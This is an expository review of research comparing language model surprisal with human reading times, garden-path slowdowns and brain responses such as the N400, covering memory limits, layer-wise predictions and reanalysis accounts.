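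The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text or fewer. About 40% of the words in its collection come from speech to children or text written for them. According to Oh and Linzen, the competition has shown that models can learn robust generalizations about language from this much text, but has not yet shown that such models predict words as people do.

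Limiting the training text does not automatically produce the best fit to reading times. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small models on 10 million and 100 million words from the BabyLM collection, and the models trained on 100 million words predicted reading times better. The fit of the Pythia models kept improving until they had processed two billion tokens, more than ten times the words a 12-year-old has met. One likely reason is that transformers learn less from each sentence than children do, so training a model on a child's quantity of text removes its unfair advantage but leaves it a poorer predictor than a child.

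Pythia's fit to reading times peaked at two billion tokens because of the training settings its developers chose, so we can learn little about people from that figure. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained GPT-2-style models and varied how much text the models processed between parameter updates. The amount of training text that gave the best fit varied widely, spanning three orders of magnitude when the Pythia results were included.

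### Memory that readers lack

In three of the four reading corpora that Aoyama and Wilcox used, the peaks did coincide with a sudden change in how the models use earlier text. A transformer represents each word partly as a weighted average of the representations of earlier words, a process called attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which calculates its own weights. Early in training, some heads quickly specialize. Some link a word to the word it depends on grammatically. Others, called induction heads, allow the model to copy from earlier text. If "Anna Karenina" has occurred in the text and "Anna" comes up again, an induction head gives a high weight to the word that followed "Anna" the first time, which raises the probability of "Karenina".

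Copying of this kind requires an exact record of earlier text. Transformers have this for everything in their context window, which can hold tens of thousands or even millions of tokens, but readers quickly forget most exact wording. In one of Oh and Linzen's examples, a nineteenth-century Russian novel with a large cast, a model can retrieve a minor character's name far more easily than a reader can.

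Models and people differ most clearly when a text repeats a passage. The second time, large models give the repeated words probabilities near 1. People predict the words much less accurately, and they speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also confuse similar words in memory. They sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is singular, an error that transformers make much less often.

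Several researchers have therefore limited models' use of context. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) reports that models fitted reading times better when they could use less of the preceding text. According to Aoyama and Wilcox, a single preceding word of context worked particularly well for Japanese. In 2024 Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli kept the whole context but reduced the influence of distant words in GPT-2, which also improved the fit. However, they chose the strength of this decay to fit the reading times, and the best-fitting decay was very slight.

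Thamma and Heilbron built the limit in from the start of training. Their models multiply each attention weight by a retention value. The value is 1 for words fewer than $E$ tokens back, a buffer in which memory is perfect. For a word further back, at a distance of $d$ tokens, it is

$$B = 1 - s^{1/(e\alpha)}, \qquad s = \frac{d - E + 1}{n - E}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the context window and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The value of $s$ rises from almost 0 just outside the buffer to 1 at the far end of the window, and a larger $\alpha$ means faster forgetting. The buffer imitates the brief period when people retain the exact sound or look of what they have just heard or read. With Thamma and Heilbron's main settings, $E = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$, and a window of 256 tokens chosen for illustration, retention drops from 100% inside the buffer to 64% at a distance of 10 tokens, 28%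 at 50 and 17% at 100.

They trained ten pairs of models on each quantity of text, and the two models in a pair differed only in the decay. Forgetting with the buffer improved language learning slightly but consistently. After training on 100 million words, the forgetting models had a perplexity about 2% lower than the models with perfect memory, and they chose correctly 2.3 percentage points more often on a test that pairs grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. But the forgetting models fitted reading times worse on both the Natural Stories and the Dundee corpus, at both quantities of training text. The result held with a second type of regression that controlled for each individual word.

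This is evidence against the simple idea that a more human-like memory makes a model's predictions more human-like, but it does not show that every limit on memory fails. The models had only 13.7 million parameters, and real forgetting depends on what a word means as well as how long ago it came. Clark, Oh and Schuler reported in 2025 that a penalty on distant words during training improved the fit. They also trained models with the kind of decay that de Varda and Marelli had used, and it made no measurable difference. The penalty that worked has a different strength in each attention head and acts over longer stretches than human working memory, so Thamma and Heilbron doubt that it imitates forgetting. On the *STRUCTURALCOST* sentences, models with limited memory came somewhat closer to human reading times at the verb, while larger models fit no better than smaller ones from the same family.

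Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether the specialized heads directly worsen the fit to reading times by switching off one head at a time. In the smallest Pythia model and the Dundee corpus, removing the heads that copy most improved the fit. In other models and corpora, this pattern was weak or reversed. But when they discouraged specialized heads from forming during training, the fit later declined less. They conclude that the heads worsen the fit mainly by changing what the model learns afterwards. A model that can use exact earlier wording may go on to learn associations that readers cannot, because readers forget that wording.

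### Predictions from the wrong layer

All of these comparisons use the probabilities from a model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) compared 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 15 sets of human data. They calculated surprisals from each earlier layer as well as the last, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did for cloze answers.

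The table shows how much surprisal from each fifth of a model's layers, from first to last, improved the regressions, averaged over the models. The figures are gains in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000. The UCL corpus consists of sentences from novels. Shain and colleagues also included the Maze task, in which readers choose between the next word and a distractor.

| Human data | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
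|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| UCL, self-paced | 24.5 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

The last layers did worst in all four of these comparisons for gaze duration and self-paced reading, but they did best by a wide margin in the Maze data. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that choosing between two words, as the Maze task requires, makes participants use more of the context than ordinary reading does.

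Larger models generally fitted reading times as well as smaller ones, or better, when each model's best-fitting layer was used instead of its last. This suggests that the earlier layers of a large model contain something like a smaller, more human-like model.

Choosing the best layer favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from. The smallest Pythia in common use has 6 layers and the largest has 36, and the best of 36 attempts tends to beat the best of 6 even if every layer is equally good on average. Riccio and Maturo also point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer and measured its fit on the same data. But one lucky layer cannot explain the whole result, because in models with a billion or more parameters, typically about 80% of the earlier layers fit reading data better than the last layer of any model in the same family. This share was often lower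 with a second method, which trains a small translator for each layer to make its output easier to read off.

The claim has two exceptions. In the Natural Stories Maze data, larger models fitted worse even at their best layers. In a test of multilingual models on gaze durations in 13 languages, the last layer was seldom the best, but larger models still fitted worse in several languages. Multilingual models may process other languages partly through English in their middle layers, which would make those layers a poor source of predictions for a language such as Finnish.

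Later work also suggests that a layer's depth matters. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) predicted eye movements from the lists of numbers inside mGPT, without converting them to word probabilities. Early layers best predicted early measures, such as first fixations, and later layers suited measures that include rereading. However, a regression can extract much more from such a list than from one surprisal value. Riccio and Maturo cite a 2026 study in which untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit obtained with such lists, so a good fit need not reflect anything the model has learned about language.

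The best layer also depends on the text. A 2026 study by Kuribayashi and others, described in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), found that earlier layers best fit reading times for ordinary text and deeper layers best fit those for sentences with difficult grammar. This makes sense if readers normally rely on nearby words and use more of the context when the grammar is difficult. But a researcher who chooses the layer separately for each kind of text can fit almost any pattern, so the account needs a rule for choosing the layer before anyone looks at the reading times.

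### Whether the explanations conflict

Early layers may fit reading times well because they have not yet used the knowledge and distant context that make a large model's final predictions better than people's. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisals from early layers resemble those computed from word pairs, while surprisals from later layers resemble those of the most accurate model in their study. Switching to an earlier layer reduced the errors most on rare and long words, which large models' final layers predict too well.

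Oh and Linzen want researchers to build new models with human-like memory, trained on human-like amounts of text, whereas the layer results suggest that existing models already contain suitable predictions. The Maze data are a problem for the second approach, because later layers fit them best, so using an early layer doesn't help, and larger models still do worse. Excess knowledge in the final prediction would explain this, but nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

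A large model's knowledge and its memory for context are hard to separate, because it uses both to predict a rare word. Oh, Yue and Schuler limited the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Surprisals for the rarest words rose for every model, but more for the larger ones, so the larger models had made more use of distant text. The larger models also had stronger associations between neighbouring words, which remain when the context is cut. This may be why shortening the context improves a large model's fit to reading times without making it equivalent to a small model.

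Thamma and Heilbron's models are the strongest evidence that neither explanation is complete. They were trained on too little text to have superhuman knowledge, and their memory was worse than an ordinary transformer's, yet they predicted text better and reading times worse. The fit worsened mostly on rare words, as it does with large models, but the regressions did not systematically underestimate reading times for those words as they do with large models. Surprisals that are too low therefore cannot be the cause. It is still unclear what else forgetting changed in these models.

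Most of the other evidence comes from reading corpora that were not designed to separate the effects of knowledge and memory. Oh and Linzen propose experiments to separate them. One would time people reading sentences about real people and places, then ask whether they already knew each fact. Readers who know where Elvis was born should read "Tupelo" faster than those who don't, and a model's surprisal should fit their reading times better. Another would have people read texts that mention a list of items or a character's name and return to it later, while varying the length of the list and the amount of text in between. If large models fit worse because of their superhuman memory, the fit should decline as the list and the intervening text get longer, even when the text requires no special knowledge.

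## Sentences that mislead the reader

Surprisal predicts reading times fairly well in ordinary prose such as novels and newspaper articles. But most sentences in these texts are easy, so a theory could fit the texts and still fail on difficult sentences. According to surprisal theory, each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time everywhere, so difficult sentences need no separate explanation. Garden-path sentences, such as Hale's example about the horse and the barn, are a good test of this claim because they slow readers down so much.

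### A misleading sentence and its control

Most people who read "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" first assume that the girl gave a lamb something to eat. The word "remained" rules this out, because it needs a subject and the lamb is already the object of "fed". In the correct interpretation, somebody served the girl lamb, and she stayed calm. Adding "who was" removes the ambiguity, as in "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". People read "remained" more slowly in the first version, and the word's length and frequency can't explain this because they are the same in both. Researchers call this difference in reading time the garden-path effect. They also measure it on the next word or two, because the slowdown can continue past the word that causes it, which is known as spillover.

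The largest set of measurements comes from Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. They timed 2,000 people reading three types of garden-path sentence, with 24 sentences of each type and the same words at the critical point. The table shows the average slowdown on the word after "remained", where it was largest, with 95% credible intervals.

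| Misleading sentence | What the control adds | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms (179 to 224) |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after "attacked" | 150 ms (117 to 184) |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms (34 to 92) |

In the "attacked" sentence, readers first think the lamb was attacked, but "the lamb" is the subject of the next clause. In the "found" sentence, they first think the girl found the lamb, but she found that the lamb remained calm.

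### From ordinary sentences to difficult ones

Hale and Levy showed that the disambiguating word in garden-path sentences has a higher surprisal than it has in the control. In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) argue that, to explain the garden-path effect, the surprisal must also be high enough to account for the whole slowdown.

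The researchers use the ordinary sentences that experimenters mix in with the misleading ones to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then multiply that rate by the difference in the critical words' surprisal between the misleading version and the control. If surprisal theory is right, the result should match the measured slowdown.

An earlier laboratory study found a slowdown of 70 milliseconds for "attacked" sentences. At Smith and Levy's measured rate of about 4 milliseconds per bit, the disambiguating word would need 70 / 4 = 17.5 more bits of surprisal in the misleading sentence than in the control, making it about 185,000 times less likely there.

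Van Schijndel and Linzen used newer self-paced reading data, in which the average slowdowns were only 28 milliseconds for "attacked" sentences, 22 for "fed" sentences and 15 for "found" sentences. Each bit of surprisal added about 1.1 milliseconds to the next word and about 0.4 to each of the two words after that, or roughly 2 in total. A slowdown of 28 milliseconds therefore requires 14 extra bits. If the word has 4 bits in the control sentence, it needs 18 in the misleading one, which is a probability of about 1 in 260,000.

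The surprisals came from two recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model that processes text one word at a time. One was trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap opera dialogue. Wikipedia sentences average 27 words, against 9 in the soap operas, so complicated grammar might be less surprising to a model trained only on Wikipedia than to people. The two models made nearly identical predictions. Both predicted a slowdown for every type of sentence, but always one that was much too small. They also predicted slightly more difficulty for "found" sentences than for "attacked" sentences, whereas people found the "attacked" sentences harder. Assuming a larger slowdown per bit of surprisal could not correct this order.

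The networks could produce surprisals above 18 bits and regularly did so for words in the ordinary sentences. The misleading sentences led them to wrong predictions too. After "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers", the Wikipedia model predicted that the sentence would end, as a reader would, but it assigned too low a surprisal to the next word, "conducted".

The gap was much larger with 2,000 readers. GPT-2 gives "remained relatively calm" about 4 more bits in the "fed" sentence than in its control. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) simplifies the rate to 2 milliseconds per bit, which predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds. People took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read the three words. Matching this at 2 milliseconds per bit would take 150 bits, which means the words would have to be about $10^{45}$ times less likely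 in the misleading sentence than in the control.

Huang and colleagues also found that neither GPT-2 nor the Wikipedia network predicted which types of sentence are harder. The slowdown for individual "attacked" sentences ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds. These differences were much the same in two random halves of the participants, so they were not noise, but surprisal explained only some of them.

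### Building one analysis and repairing it

An older account of garden-path sentences can explain large slowdowns. In the 1970s, Lyn Frazier and other psycholinguists proposed that readers settle on a single analysis as quickly as they can, preferring simple structures and attaching each new word to the phrase they are already building. When a later word does not fit, they have to repair the analysis, a process called reanalysis. Under surprisal theory, readers have nothing to repair because they have kept the correct analysis in mind all along, with a low probability.

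Reanalysis can explain why some misleading sentences are harder than others. In 1999 Patrick Sturt and colleagues suggested that the difficulty depends on how much of the structure the reader has to change. In the "found" sentence, the lamb is still part of what the girl found. In the "attacked" sentence, it has to move out of the clause that begins with "when" and become the subject of the main clause, which is a bigger change. This explanation doesn't use the probabilities of the two structures.

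Other versions of the account give probability a role. Daniel Grodner and colleagues proposed in 2003 that readers suppress the failed analysis and then process the words again in the ordinary way. Unlikely words would then slow the reader twice, which would exaggerate the effect of surprisal. This fits van Schijndel and Linzen's finding that, in the "fed" and "found" sentences, their models roughly predicted how the slowdown would be spread over the critical words but not how large it would be. In the "attacked" sentences, the models got both wrong.

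Reanalysis does not always succeed. After the "fed" sentence, Huang and colleagues asked, "Did the girl feed the lamb?" The right answer is no, but people answered such questions correctly only 44% of the time, and 37% of the time for "attacked" sentences, when guessing would have given 50%. Many readers evidently kept at least some of their first interpretation after reading a word that rules it out. Neither a simple repair account nor Levy's easily explains this, since in Levy's account "remained" should shift nearly all of the reader's belief to the correct analysis.

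The two accounts differ most clearly in which readers should slow down. If the extra effort comes from surprisal, every reader should slow down at "remained" by an amount that depends on how unexpected the word is. If it comes from repair, only readers whose analysis has failed should slow down, and they may slow down a lot. Self-paced reading cannot separate these possibilities, because participants cannot look back at earlier words and every kind of delay is recorded in the same key-press time.

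### Eyes that move forward and eyes that turn back

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore showed each of the benchmark's sentences whole on a single line and tracked people's eyes. They recorded 424 native English speakers at four American universities and kept the data of 368, excluding those who blinked too often at the critical words or did badly on the comprehension questions. The six constructions were the three garden-path types, relative clauses such as "the bus driver who the kids followed", clauses that could describe either of two people, and sentences with a verb that disagrees with its subject.

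The team calculated 409 sets of surprisals, so that one badly chosen model could not easily explain a failure. The models included GPT-2, Pythia models saved at many points during training, recurrent networks, networks that build explicit grammatical structure, and models that randomly forget some of the preceding words. As in the earlier studies, the team estimated the rate per bit only from ordinary sentences.

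The four measures all depend on what readers do after first looking at a word. Forward reading time is the time spent on the word during visits that end with the eyes moving right. The regression rate is the share of first visits that end with the eyes jumping back to an earlier word. Regressive gaze duration is the time spent on the word before such a jump. Regressive go-past time also includes the rereading that follows, until the reader moves past the word.

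The table shows how much the ambiguity increased three of these measures on average across the three garden-path types, along with the closest prediction from any of the main models.

| Measure | Disambiguating word, readers | Disambiguating word, closest model | Next word, readers | Next word, closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Regression rate | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
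| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the slowdown well when the eyes kept moving forward. At the disambiguating word, the 95% interval for the slowdown was 6 to 27 milliseconds, which included GPT-2's prediction of 12. The one clear exception was the word after "remained" in "fed" sentences, where forward reading slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11.

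Surprisal greatly underestimated the effect of ambiguity when readers looked back. Ambiguity roughly doubled how often readers looked back, while the models predicted an increase of at most a fifth. Before looking back, readers also spent 51 milliseconds longer on the word than in the control, while the models predicted at most 6 milliseconds longer.

For relative clauses, too, the predictions were close for forward reading time but far too low for regressions. "The bus driver who the kids followed" is harder to read than "the bus driver who followed the kids". Forward reading time on "the" was 17 milliseconds longer in the harder version, and GPT-2 predicted 14. Regressions from "kids" were 154% more frequent, but the largest predicted increase was 24%.

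Timkey and colleagues compared disambiguating words in garden-path sentences with words in ordinary sentences that had the same surprisal according to GPT-2. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, go-past time averaged 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences and 802 in ordinary ones. Any rule that predicts reading time from GPT-2's surprisal alone must give both groups the same time, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. This holds even if effort rises faster than linearly with surprisal, as some researchers have argued.

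A higher rate per bit would not account for the slowdown either. For go-past time, the highest rate consistent with the ordinary sentences is 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the model with that rate gave no word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits. Even if the word with that surprisal had been perfectly predictable in the control, the predicted slowdown would be 310 milliseconds, about half of the 584 that readers showed.

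The evidence that surprisal explains forward reading is weaker than the evidence that it fails to explain rereading. Forward reading time leaves out every visit that ended in a jump back, so it covers only the visits where readers had least trouble. The effects are also small and the estimates imprecise, and the team could not test whether surprisal predicts which individual sentences slow forward reading more. But the more usual eye-tracking measures, which combine both kinds of visit, led to broadly the same conclusions, and selecting easy visits cannot explain why surprisal fails to account for the difficult ones.

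Timkey and colleagues conclude that these sentences cause extra difficulty on only some readings. On many readings, people get past the disambiguating word with about the delay that surprisal predicts, but on others they fail to fit the word into the sentence and go back. It is still unclear why they fail. They may notice two interpretations that cannot both be true, fail to retrieve an earlier word they need from memory, or have discarded every analysis that would accommodate the new word.

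It is also unclear what surprisal measures when reading goes smoothly. In E-Z Reader, an influential model of eye movements, the eyes move forward mainly as fast as the reader recognizes words, and fitting a word into the sentence affects eye movements only when the reader fails to do it. Surprisal might then reflect word recognition alone, or it might also reflect the work of successfully fitting the word into the sentence.

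### Whether models keep too many analyses open

Defenders of surprisal theory can reply that these probabilities come from models, not people. A language model may still give some probability to the correct analysis of "The girl fed the lamb" after a reader has dropped it. "Remained" would then surprise the reader much more than the model's probability suggests, and the theory could be right even though the estimates are wrong.

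Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with networks that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. The experimenter decides how many analyses such a network keeps after each word, and the team tried twelve limits from 1 to 1,000. The probability of the next word is an average over the remaining analyses, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s, \text{context})\,P(s \mid \text{context})$$

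In an invented example, the correct analysis of "The girl fed the lamb" has a probability of 0.01 and gives "remained" a probability of 0.02. The wrong analysis has a probability of 0.99 and gives "remained" only 0.0001. Together they give "remained" a probability of about 0.0003 (0.0002 + 0.000099), or a surprisal of 11.7 bits. If the model drops the correct analysis, the probability falls to 0.0001 and the surprisal rises by 1.6 bits to 13.3, which adds only about 3 milliseconds of reading time at 2 milliseconds per bit. Dropping the correct analysis raises surprisal a lot only if "remained" is almost impossible under the wrong one.

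The networks behaved much like this. Predicted garden-path effects were generally largest when a network kept two to ten analyses, and they shrank when it kept more. They were smallest when it kept only one, because the analyses were so poor that "remained" was surprising in the control sentence too. Even the largest predicted effects were a small fraction of the human ones.

The team also forced the networks into the misreading by deleting every analysis in which somebody served the girl lamb. The predicted effects were still far too small, because the networks gave "remained" too much probability even in a structure where it is ungrammatical. A different method of choosing which analyses to keep would have the same problem.

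A limit on how many analyses readers keep also conflicts with data on ordinary reading. The same networks fitted reading times for ordinary sentences better when they kept more analyses, with little gain beyond about 25. If readers have a fixed capacity, they cannot keep many analyses in easy sentences and be limited to a few in difficult ones.

These results do not rule out that people find "remained" far less likely under the wrong analysis than these networks do. To defend surprisal theory on that ground, researchers would need a model that gives such words probabilities low enough to account for the slowdowns.

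### Retraining a model on the reading times

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* describes such a model. The researchers made it by training GPT-2 further on the garden-path sentences from the 2,000-reader benchmark, adjusting its parameters to bring the reading times calculated from its surprisals closer to the real ones.

In early trials, training lowered the surprisal of the words around the critical region. Fewer bits then had to account for the same ordinary reading times, so the estimated reading time per bit rose, which inflated the predicted slowdowns. To prevent this, the researchers penalized any change in the time per bit.

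For each test, they held out one sentence pair of each type and trained on other pairs that shared neither its ambiguous verb nor its critical words. They repeated this 23 times. The smallest GPT-2 did best, and the table shows how much of the human slowdown on the word after "remained" it reproduced for the held-out sentences.

| Type of sentence | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
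| "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| "attacked" | 15% | 73% |
| "found" | 19% | 83% |

The retrained model also ranked the three types in the same order as people did. When the researchers trained it only on "fed" sentences, its predictions for the other two types also improved. The predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for "found" sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 for "attacked" sentences. The model had therefore learned more than the "fed" pattern, though it may have learned just a general tendency to be more surprised by a verb that does not fit.

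This proves that one set of probabilities can account for most of the garden-path effect and still predict ordinary reading times, with the same number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal for both. It undermines the argument that, because every model tested so far has failed, no probabilities could succeed. It does not show that readers have these probabilities. GPT-2 got them from the reading times, and nobody has shown that a person or a model could acquire them from experience with English. Retraining also made GPT-2 a worse model of English text. Its perplexity on one set of stories rose from 53 to 80, and its score on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 82% to 80%.

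The researchers do not claim to have ruled out reanalysis. If surprisal theory only describes the problem readers solve, repairing a failed analysis could be part of how they solve it. The two accounts conflict only if surprisal theory also includes the claim that readers hold the competing analyses in mind at the same time, because then readers would have nothing to rebuild. The researchers also worry that such a flexible method makes the theory hard to refute.

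The retrained models still miss at least a sixth of the slowdown in each type of garden-path sentence. Retraining worked much less well for "the reporter that the senator attacked", where it recovered at most 22% of the slowdown. Before retraining, the models predicted that people would speed up at "attacked", because the words before it make a verb more likely.

The eye-movement data may be a harder test for the retrained GPT-2. The researchers trained and tested it only on self-paced reading times, which combine the time spent reading forward with the time spent recovering from a mistake. Ordinary GPT-2 already predicts roughly the right slowdown when the eyes move forward. A version that predicts four to ten times as much slowdown in the same sentences should come closer to the rereading data but would probably predict far too much slowdown for forward reading.

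### Earlier and later layers

For ordinary prose, surprisals from a model's earlier layers usually fit reading times better than those from its last layer, so they might do the same for garden-path sentences. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) tested every layer of 19 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models on the benchmark's self-paced reading times.

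For difficult sentences, the result was the opposite. Later layers predicted more slowdown than early layers, but no layer of any model predicted as much as readers showed. Early layers gave the critical words almost the same surprisal in the misleading sentence and its control, so they predicted hardly any slowdown. One likely reason is that these layers rely on neighbouring words, and "the lamb remained" is a normal sequence on its own.

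The team then measured how well each layer fitted reading times around the critical word. In the largest Pythia model, deeper layers tended to fit better for the misleading "fed" sentences (a correlation of 0.88 between depth and fit) and worse for their controls (−0.83). The best layer therefore depends on whether the sentence is misleading, even when the critical words are the same.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people usually read with shallow predictions, based mostly on nearby words, and process the context more deeply when a sentence becomes difficult. Something in the reader must trigger that switch, but language models have no such trigger because they run every word through all their layers. The team also tried to measure the switch by comparing the predictions of the first and last layers. A large difference went with longer reading times, but the predicted garden-path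 slowdown was still under 10 milliseconds.

### Combining prediction with repair

If surprisal accounts for smooth reading and something else accounts for recovery, then according to Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, a complete model must calculate how difficult a word is to process normally, detect when an analysis of the sentence has failed, and calculate how difficult that analysis is to repair. They think language models could do the first two, using surprisal to measure normal difficulty and a sudden jump in surprisal to detect failure.

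Reanalysis theories can predict that the "attacked" sentence should be harder to repair than the "found" sentence, but not that one should slow readers by 150 milliseconds and the other by 64. Researchers could show that surprisal theory's predictions were wrong because the theory made them in milliseconds. A repair model would have to predict how often readers turn back and how long they then spend rereading, and those predictions could also turn out to be wrong.

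## Brain responses to unexpected words

A reading time is a single duration, so it doesn't show whether a word was hard to recognize, hard to fit into the sentence, or both. The brain's response to a word lasts about a second, and different parts of it depend on different properties of the word. Researchers can therefore test which parts vary with surprisal, and they have studied the N400 most.

### Measuring an N400 effect

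The voltage at the scalp fluctuates constantly, which usually hides the response to a single word. Experimenters therefore record many people reading many sentences, some containing an expected word and some an unexpected one. They line up the recordings at the moment the word appears and average them separately for expected and unexpected words. Each average is an event-related potential, or ERP. The N400 effect is the difference between the two averages about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears, at electrodes over the centre and back of the head. It is typically about 4 microvolts for the last words of sentences written for experiments.

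Sentences from a novel don't come in matched pairs, so researchers analyze them with regression. Frank, Otten and colleagues (2015), in *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words*, recorded 24 people reading 205 sentences from little-known novels, with a new word appearing about every 700 milliseconds. For each word and each reader, they averaged the voltage over the N400 period at 12 electrodes, which gave about 32,000 measurements. They predicted these measurements from the word's length, frequency, position and surprisal, and from the voltage just before the word appeared. Including the earlier voltage prevents a slow drift in the recording from looking like a response to the word.

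The surprisals came from n-gram models, recurrent networks and probabilistic grammars, all very small by today's standards. Frank and colleagues examined six ERP responses, using half of the readers to find possible effects and the other half to test them. Only the link between surprisal and the N400 was confirmed in the second half. The N400 grew by about 0.2 microvolts for each standard deviation of surprisal, and by about 1 microvolt over the full range. The effect came mostly from content words, and function words such as "the" showed no reliable effect.

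Models that predicted text better also predicted the N400 better, almost without exception. Frank and colleagues took this as evidence that surprisal itself was responsible, because any confounding variable would also have to account for the effect growing with the models' accuracy. But the N400 may instead depend on how closely a word's meaning relates to the preceding text, which more accurate models may also capture better.

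Surprisal from modern models predicts the N400 better than cloze probabilities alone. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing*, combined eight English datasets with 492 participants. Surprisals from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion explained differences in the N400 that cloze probabilities did not. This doesn't show that the models' surprisals reflect people's expectations better than people's own answers do, because cloze probabilities are coarse for unlikely words. Giving the models all the earlier sentences that participants had read improved the fit further, but by much less.

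### Predictions about sounds, grammar and meaning

A word can be unexpected because of its sound, its grammatical category or its meaning, and surprisal combines all three. Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022), in *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, tried to separate them. They analyzed EEG recordings of 19 people listening to an hour of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They also recorded three people listening to nine hours of Sherlock Holmes stories with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and locates the source of that activity better than EEG does. They used GPT-2 "purely as a tool" to estimate how expected each word was, and did not propose it as a model of the listener.

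They first compared three regressions. One contained no measure of prediction. Another assumed that people predict only where the text strongly suggests a particular word, and that the response changes in proportion to the word's probability. The third, which used the surprisal of every word, predicted brain activity best in the EEG data and in each of the three MEG participants. In the EEG data, surprising words produced a more negative voltage that peaked at 400 milliseconds, as the N400 does.

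The team then split GPT-2's prediction into predictions about the next word's grammatical category, meaning and sounds. After "It made the boy sad to", the likely next words include "think" and "see". Adding up the probabilities of all the verbs gives the probability that the next word is a verb, which is used to calculate the surprisal of the word's category. For meaning, they represented each possible word by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities, and measured how far the actual word's embedding was from this average. For sounds, they calculated how expected each speech sound was, given the sounds already heard in the word and GPT-2's probabilities for the possible words.

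| What was unexpected | EEG response | Time after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sound | more negative | 100–500 ms, peaking at 250–300 ms |
| Grammatical category | more positive, at the front of the head | 200–500 ms |
| Meaning | more positive | 600–1,100 ms |

In the MEG data, unexpected meanings affected a wide range of brain areas, while unexpected categories and sounds affected smaller areas, mostly in the temporal lobe. The exact timing varied considerably among the three MEG participants, so the times in the table describe an average listener. Predictions of speech sounds that weighted the possible words by GPT-2's probabilities fitted the recordings better than predictions that weighted them by overall frequency. This suggests that listeners use the preceding sentences even when identifying individual sounds.

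These results show that the brain responds differently to different kinds of unexpectedness, but not that it makes separate predictions from separate sources of information. This is because all three measures come from GPT-2's predictions of whole words, and GPT-2 uses any clue that helps it predict the next word.

The early response to an unexpected grammatical category also conflicts with earlier experiments. Ungrammatical sentences typically produce the P600, a positive deflection that often appears about 600 milliseconds or more after the word. Heilbron and colleagues suggest that the early response may come from registering the word's category, while the P600 comes from revising the structure of the whole sentence. Category surprisal may be a poor measure of that revision, just as word surprisal is for garden-path sentences.

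### What happens as models improve

Frank and colleagues' models were too weak to show whether the fit to brain data eventually declines as models become more accurate, as it does for reading times. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2026) tested this with 17 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models. One fMRI dataset came from 78 people listening to the Natural Stories. The scanner measured blood flow every two seconds, and blood flow responds slowly, so each measurement reflects many words. Lin and Schuler spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds, using a standard curve for the delayed response, and predicted activity in the brain's language areas. Surprisal from larger models fitted held-out data significantly worse.

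The other dataset, from people reading short passages, has only one measurement per sentence, so Lin and Schuler used the surprisal of the sentence's last word. This is a crude measure, because a sentence with a difficult middle and a predictable ending counts as easy. Larger models also fitted this dataset worse. When the researchers averaged the data over participants, the decline in fit remained significant for the Natural Stories but not for the short passages.

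Lin and Schuler's regressions for the Natural Stories data controlled for a word's length and position but not its frequency. Smaller models give rare words higher surprisals than larger models do, so some of the smaller models' advantage could come from the effect of frequency on the brain. Lin and Schuler attribute the larger models' worse fit, as with reading times, to surprisals that are too low for many nouns and adjectives, and they expect newer and larger models to fit much worse.

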